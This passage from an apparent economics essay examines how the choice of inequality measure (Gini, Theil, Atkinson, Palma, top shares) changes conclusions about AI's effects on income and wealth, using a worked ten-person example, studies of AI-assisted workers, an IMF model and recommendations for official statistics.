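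This still compares workers with other workers. If AI lowered pay by 5% for exposed and unexposed workers alike, the comparison would show no effect. It also leaves out profits, which may be the larger part of the effect. To include them, researchers would have to link companies that adopt or sell AI to their owners and estimate how much of the profit came from AI. Piketty and colleagues call a register of US business owners the most important possible improvement to American inequality data. Researchers in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden already have such links, so the first good estimate of how AI has affected owners may come from one of those countries, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

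## How the choice of measure changes the conclusion about AI

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same two lists of incomes, one with AI and one without, depending on which inequality measure they use. Suppose that without AI the ten people have their usual incomes of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 30 and 80, and that with AI they have 6, 8, 10, 12, 12, 12, 14, 16, 24 and 100. AI tools make the four lowest-paid people more productive, and each earns 2 more. The fifth person's income doesn't change. The next four do office work that AI now partly does, and they lose 2, 2, 4 and 6. The richest person owns shares in the companies that sell the AI and gains 20. Total income grows by 7%, from 200 to 214.

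| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change | Owner's income that would leave the measure unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p90/p10 | 7.5 | 4.0 | −47% | none |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.476 | 0.435 | −9% | 117 |
| Palma ratio | 2.86 | 2.78 | −3% | 103 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.466 | 0.464 | −0.3% | 101 |
| Mean log deviation (MLD) | 0.372 | 0.381 | +2% | 98 |
| Theil index | 0.402 | 0.479 | +19% | 85 |
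| Top 10% share | 40% | 46.7% | +17% | 76 |

The last column holds the other nine incomes at their levels with AI and varies only the owner's. If the owner had ended up with 90, only the Theil index and the top share would have risen. With 110, only p90/p10 and the Atkinson index would have fallen. One more unit for the owner would have changed the Gini result from "slightly more equal" to "slightly less equal".

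The disagreement is possible because the Lorenz curves cross.

| Poorest part of the population | Share of income without AI | Share of income with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 9% | 11.2% |
| 40% | 14% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 22.4% |
| 60% | 27% | 28.0% |
| 70% | 35% | 34.6% |
| 80% | 45% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 60% | 53.3% |

The Gini depends on the sum of these heights. The new curve is higher by a total of 10.8 points in the first six rows and lower by 10.1 in the last three, so the changes almost cancel. The Palma ratio falls because the income of the bottom 40% rose by 29% and the owner's rose by only 25%. The ratio leaves out the middle five, whose combined income fell from 92 to 78.

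With ε = 2, the Atkinson index depends on the average of 1/x, where x is a person's income. Raising the poorest person's income from 4 to 6 lowers that person's term by 0.083, twice the total increase caused by the losses in the middle. The MLD rises because growth adds 0.068 to the logarithm of the mean but only 0.059 to the average logarithm of incomes, as the losses in the middle cancel two thirds of the effect of the raises at the bottom. The Theil index also rises, because the owner's term increases by 1.7 while the other nine together fall by 0.9.

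The Atkinson index rises for any ε below about 1.14 and falls for any higher value. That threshold lies within the range of 1 to 2 that most tax systems imply. At the British government's official value of 1, measured inequality rises slightly, from 0.311 to 0.317, while at the competing British estimate of 1.5 it falls from 0.406 to 0.389. Equivalent income rises at both values, so someone using either value would judge the society better off overall. But four of the ten people have lost income, so the growth fails even the weakest test of being broadly shared.

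### British incomes since 1990

Inequality measures have already disagreed in this way in Britain. Jenkins calculated several of them from one household survey, all using disposable income adjusted for household size.

| Measure of UK income inequality | Change, 1990 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| p90/p10 | −8% (from 4.38 to 4.04) |
| Gini coefficient | +3% |
| Theil index | +21% |
| Half the squared coefficient of variation | about +80% |

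A household at the 10th percentile got closer to one at the 90th, while the richest moved further ahead of both. This has little to do with AI, but AI could cause a similar change. Commentators mostly quoted the Gini. In 2016, a deputy governor of the Bank of England said that income inequality was "broadly unchanged" over the past quarter century, which was true for the Gini but not for the Theil index.

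A few very rich households in the sample may drive the measures that rose most. When the analysts whose work Jenkins was discussing dropped the richest and poorest 1% of each year's sample, half the squared coefficient of variation stayed roughly stable from 1990. The index therefore rose by 80% with that 2% of the sample and hardly at all without it. Jenkins objected to dropping those households, and two other measures support him. The Theil index, which is less sensitive to outliers, also rose, and so did the top 1% share, which comes from tax records.

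The definition of income matters as much as the formula. In the 1960s and 1970s, subtracting housing costs from income raised the British Gini by only about 1 point on a 100-point scale. For the last two decades, the increase has been 4 to 5 points, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income on housing. The standard Gini, which doesn't subtract housing costs, has risen by about 1 point in total since 1990.

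### Do the lowest paid gain?

The best-known evidence that AI helps less skilled workers most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents while a large American software company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 34% for novices and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with over six months' experience. The 2025 journal version reports an average gain of 15% and small declines in quality among the most skilled agents.

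Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure issues resolved per hour. Suppose a novice resolves 2 an hour and an expert 3. A 34% gain for the novice cuts the ratio of their output from 1.5 to 1.12, and if pay follows output, every relative measure of their pay gap falls. But if the company leaves their hourly wages unchanged, the pay gap stays the same and the company keeps the gain. The top income share would then rise, because owners of companies are mostly rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data don't show wages, total demand for labor or the skills of the people the company hired afterward.

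The pay gap within an occupation can also narrow while inequality grows among all workers. Suppose two support agents earn 15 and 25 and two software engineers earn 50 and 70. AI raises the first agent's pay to 22, leaves the second agent's at 25, and raises both engineers' pay by 30%, to 65 and 91. The agents now earn almost the same, but among all four people the MLD rises from 0.167 to 0.178 and the Gini from 0.297 to 0.304.

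In an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the conclusion depended on the measure of quality. The company gave a random group of support agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The weakest agents' ratings improved most, while the ratings of the top fifth fell and their customers came back more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool interrupted the way the best agents handled several chats at once. An inequality measure would count the narrower gap in ratings as an improvement, although it narrowed partly because the best agents' ratings fell.

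*AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem to solve. Access to AI removed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. The experiment again measured performance on a single task, so the result doesn't show what an employer would pay for that performance.

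Evidence on actual pay is less encouraging for the lowest paid. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, and they found no significant effect among top earners. They estimate that the 5.8 million affected workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

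If these estimates are right, almost any measure of wage inequality would rise, the opposite of what the customer-support study suggests. Both findings could be true if novices produce more but their employers keep the gain, which is how Edlich and Slok interpret their result. However, they measure the average wage of an occupation, which can fall when well-paid people leave, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

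By contrast, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that between 2018 and 2024 wage growth was lowest in the neighborhoods most exposed to generative AI, where people have the most schooling, and held fairly steady in the least exposed ones. This narrowed wage gaps, mainly by holding down high pay. The study compares neighborhoods rather than individual workers, and in two of its six years the pandemic disrupted business and no chatbot was widely available.

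Any fall in US wage inequality would also need to be compared with the trend before AI. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) reports that US wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since. A slight fall in the wage Gini between 2022 and 2026 could be a continuation of that narrowing.

### Entry-level hiring and people without a wage

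In the scenario, office workers lose income but keep their jobs. So far, the clearest American evidence is about young people whom companies don't hire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extend their payroll study to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

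Other measures from the same study make the change look much smaller. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 2%. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrank the relative decline in the most exposed fifth from 18% to 9%. For 2022 to 2024, the relative decline was 13% in the payroll data but 2% in a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute part of that difference to recent revisions of the survey's population weights. They call their results descriptive, since the data can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

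Leigh calls the evidence on AI and early-career employment mixed. Other research attributes the fall in early-career employment to working from home, which makes new employees harder to train. In Denmark, the companies that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall, and a government report found that entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up.

Wage statistics would show little of the American change, because base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The payroll records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and shares, which matter most in some of the exposed jobs, so pay may have changed more than they show. More importantly, a wage index covers only people with a wage. Suppose the ten incomes are wages, and the person earning 4 is a new graduate whose job disappears. The Gini falls from 0.466 to 0.438 when calculated over the nine remaining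 workers, an apparent improvement. If the graduate is counted with a wage of zero, it rises to 0.494. To detect a hiring freeze, a statistical office would need an index of earnings among all adults who want work, or the employment rate of young people.

### Wages and wealth in the IMF's model

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models wages and wealth separately. It adapts the automation model of Moll and colleagues to the United Kingdom, using a survey of 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation, by contrast, mostly affected low-paid routine work.

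In the model, a new technology affects incomes in three ways. Capital takes over tasks in exposed jobs, which lowers pay in those jobs. Higher productivity raises pay in general. Companies also need more capital, which raises its owners' returns. Rockall and colleagues don't know how much AI will raise the capital share, so they assume the same increase between 2014 and 2048 as automation caused between 1980 and 2014. In another version, companies decide how much AI to adopt, and they adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money.

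| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past automation | +2.05 points | +6.89 points | +5.5 points | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, same rise in capital share | −1.73 points | +7.18 points | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that also makes exposed workers more productive | −0.22 points | +7.16 points | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, with companies choosing how much to adopt | −3.91 points | +13.67 points | +10.2 points | +20.7% | −0.5% |

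In all three AI scenarios, wages become more equal and wealth less equal. Someone who reads only the wage column will conclude that AI reduces inequality, and will be more confident of this the larger the AI boom is.

The inequality of total income probably rises, because a growing share comes from capital. Splitting the Gini by income source gives a rough estimate of the increase. A capital share of 30%, a labor coefficient of 0.35 and a capital coefficient of 0.75 give a Gini of 0.47. Lowering the labor coefficient by 0.0173 and raising the capital share by 5.5 points brings the Gini to 0.48, and the larger changes in the last row of the table bring it to 0.49. Both results are probably too low, because they keep the capital coefficient fixed although wealth becomes more concentrated.

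In the third row, where AI makes exposed workers more productive, the wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points. Workers in the middle and at the top gain, while low-paid workers gain less than in the second row or lose, so an index that gives more weight to the bottom, such as the MLD, could easily rise.

The model leaves out unemployment, since people lose tasks but never jobs. They also can't change occupation, and no new kinds of work appear. The model therefore can't produce the hiring gap in the payroll data, and its wage Gini covers everyone who works.

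Rockall and colleagues also estimate the effects of a 15% tax on capital. After transfers, the wage Gini would fall by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7, but output would fall by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. The Gini would capture only the fall in inequality. Atkinson's equivalent income also accounts for the loss of income. If average income fell as much as output, an Atkinson index that started at 0.31 would have to fall to 0.06 to keep equivalent income unchanged, a far bigger change than a few Gini points. The estimated loss depends heavily on the model's assumption that the tax discourages companies from adopting AI.

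*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates the Chinese labor market, with a language model making the workers' decisions, and finds the opposite for wages. After five rounds of AI shocks, the ratio of the top tenth's average wage to the bottom tenth's rises by 45%, from 5.27 to 7.66, while the Gini rises by only 19%, from 0.325 to 0.388. The bottom tenth's average wage also rises, from 47,000 to 50,000 yuan, so a count of low-paid workers who gained would make the same simulation look fairly benign.

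### What public claims about AI rely on

Newspaper articles and essays about AI and inequality rarely say which measure they use, but readers can usually infer it. The economist Paul Krugman relies on labor's share of national income in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026). He argues that data centers use much capital and few workers, so spending on them instead of on factories and houses lowers the demand for labor. He predicts slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. He adds that a model with only workers and capitalists is too simple, because neither group is uniform. A one-point fall in labor's share raises the Gini by 0.4 points with the coefficients used above for the IMF's scenarios, and by about 0.2 points with those from US tax data for 2004.

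Others rely on the wealth of the top 1%. Huxiu's *AI加剧美国财富不平等* (2026), a column on a Chinese business website whose title means "AI worsens American wealth inequality", reports that the richest 1% of Americans held a record 32% of the wealth at the end of 2025, while the bottom half held 2.5%. The numbers match the Federal Reserve's, but they describe the level of inequality and don't show that AI raised it.

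*AI and widening wealth gap* (2026), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, quotes a warning by the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, about "divergence within countries and across countries." She bases the warning on how quickly people and companies adopt AI, but the editorial supports it with an Oxfam estimate that the ten richest billionaires own more than the poorest half of humanity. The gap in adoption can close while the gap in wealth widens, for example if free AI tools spread to every village and the companies' owners became richer. Even a carefully constructed measure of use, such as Fan and Nguyen's concentration index, can't show who gets paid for the hours AI saves.

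In August 2026, The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* reported growing evidence that AI helps "the richest people and cities pull further ahead", which is a claim about the distance between groups. Gaps between cities are one part of national inequality, and they can widen while gaps within cities narrow by more.

Claims that AI spreads its benefits more often concern wages or productivity. *New Research Shows AI Can Complement Workers, Boost Wages, and Expand Opportunity* (Wham, 2026), published on a site run by a technology industry group, makes such a claim about wages. This claim doesn't contradict Krugman's concern about the labor share, because wages and the top share can both rise if profits grow faster than pay. *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026) reports on a survey in which regular AI users said that they worked faster and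 found more creative solutions. The survey also found a gap in who benefits. Working faster benefits the worker only if it brings higher pay or easier days.

Leigh explicitly uses two measures. He expects wage gaps to narrow as novices catch up, but total income inequality to rise because the return to capital goes up. The IMF's model supports that combination. Trammell and Patel forecast an income Gini near 0.95 for a later stage, when almost all income comes from capital and wage gaps hardly matter.

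### What a small set must contain

Publishing several measures together would help readers only if the measures are explained. A useful set would need five items to show what happens to the bottom, middle and top of the distribution, whether people are better or worse off in absolute terms, and who owns the capital.

| Item | What it shows in the ten-person scenario |
|---|---|
| Income shares of the bottom 40%, the middle 50% and the top 10%, with the top 1% listed separately | 14% to 16.8%, 46% to 36.4%, and 40% to 46.7% |
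| Real income at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 4 to 6, 12 to 12, and 30 to 24 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.466 to 0.464 |
| Atkinson index at ε = 1 and ε = 2 | 0.311 to 0.317, and 0.476 to 0.435 |
| Wealth shares of the top 1% and the bottom half | depends on who owns the AI companies |

The first row, which gives income shares, is the most informative. Shares add up to 100%, so they can't all rise, and anyone who sees the bottom's gain also sees the middle's loss. The second row shows that the middle loses money as well as share. The set includes the Gini because it has the longest history and readers will look for it. The two values of the Atkinson index show readers that the conclusion depends on how much they care about the poorest. The set also includes wealth because AI can raise the value of companies years before it changes anyone's income.

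The Palma ratio isn't necessary, since readers can calculate it from the income shares. The Theil index is sensitive to top incomes, but it needs good data on the very rich, and the top 1% share gives similar information in a form that most people understand. The measures should use disposable income for all adults, not only workers. A second column for market income would show how much taxes and benefits change the distribution. The labor share and the youth employment rate could be added as early signals, because both are available sooner than data on the income distribution.

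### Selective quoting

Reporting more measures also makes it easier to pick one that supports a particular conclusion. In the scenario, a minister could accurately quote the Palma ratio, p90/p10 and the Atkinson index at ε = 2, all of which fell, and the opposition could just as accurately quote the Theil index and the top share. Both could also choose the starting year. The British Gini rose by about 40% from the mid-1970s to the start of the 1990s, so a chart that starts in 1975 shows a steep increase, and one that starts in 1990 shows almost none. Six measures, four kinds of income, two units and ten starting years make 480 possible comparisons, and someone who wants a particular result will usually find a comparison that shows it.

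An official set of measures can make selective quoting worse if readers assume that each number is a fair summary. Publishing only the Gini avoids that problem, but it let commentators conclude that British inequality hadn't changed. A small set whose parts add up to a whole seems the better compromise, because anyone misusing it has to leave out a number from the same row, which a journalist can easily notice.

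Medical researchers, who have a similar problem, register the main outcome of a trial before they see the results. The payroll study shows why that would help here. Its first headline was a 13% relative decline in young people's employment, the next was 16%, and the latest is 19%. The first two figures allow for shocks to individual companies, but the third doesn't. By the measure that gives 19% now, the decline was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in a year, not the six that the headlines suggest. The researchers disclosed the change and recalculated the earlier value, as they should, but a reader who saw only the headlines would still have got the wrong trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes the study's main results on a dashboard every month, which should make such changes easier to see.

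Even with fixed formulas, results can differ because the data vary. Two British government bodies publish Ginis for the same definition of household income, but they use different surveys and different corrections for missing top incomes. As a result, the same body's Gini has been higher in almost every year since 2001–02. A fixed set of measures would therefore have to specify the survey, the definition of income, the unit, the base year and the correction for top incomes as well as the formulas. It should also label how final each number is, as Kandasamy does by separating observed data from preliminary figures, extrapolations and projections. Official statistics on AI could use the same labels.

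Fixing a set of measures in advance is also risky because the set may be wrong. If a government had written Kandasamy's index into law in June 2026, it would now be tracking a number that adjusts for inflation twice. AI may also create problems that nobody has thought to measure, such as income that goes to AI systems instead of people. The sensible rule is to allow changes on a fixed schedule, such as every five years, and to publish the old and new versions side by side for several years. An independent statistical office should choose the measures, since a government could pick ones that it expects to show improvement.

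A statistical office could also adopt a rule for its wording. It would say that inequality rose only if the Lorenz curve moved down at some points and up at none, and that inequality fell only if the curve moved up at some points and down at none. Otherwise it would report which groups gained and lost. In the scenario, it would write, "The bottom 40% and the top 10% received a larger share of income, and the middle 50% a smaller one." Applying the rule requires only the nine points of the curve and no choice of index.

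Lorenz curves often cross, so under this rule the office might almost never say that inequality had risen. A government whose richest citizens had doubled their share could point to small gains at the bottom and call the picture mixed. This is a real weakness, but the sentence would still have to state that the top's share had doubled, and readers who think this outweighs the gains at the bottom would have the numbers to support their view.
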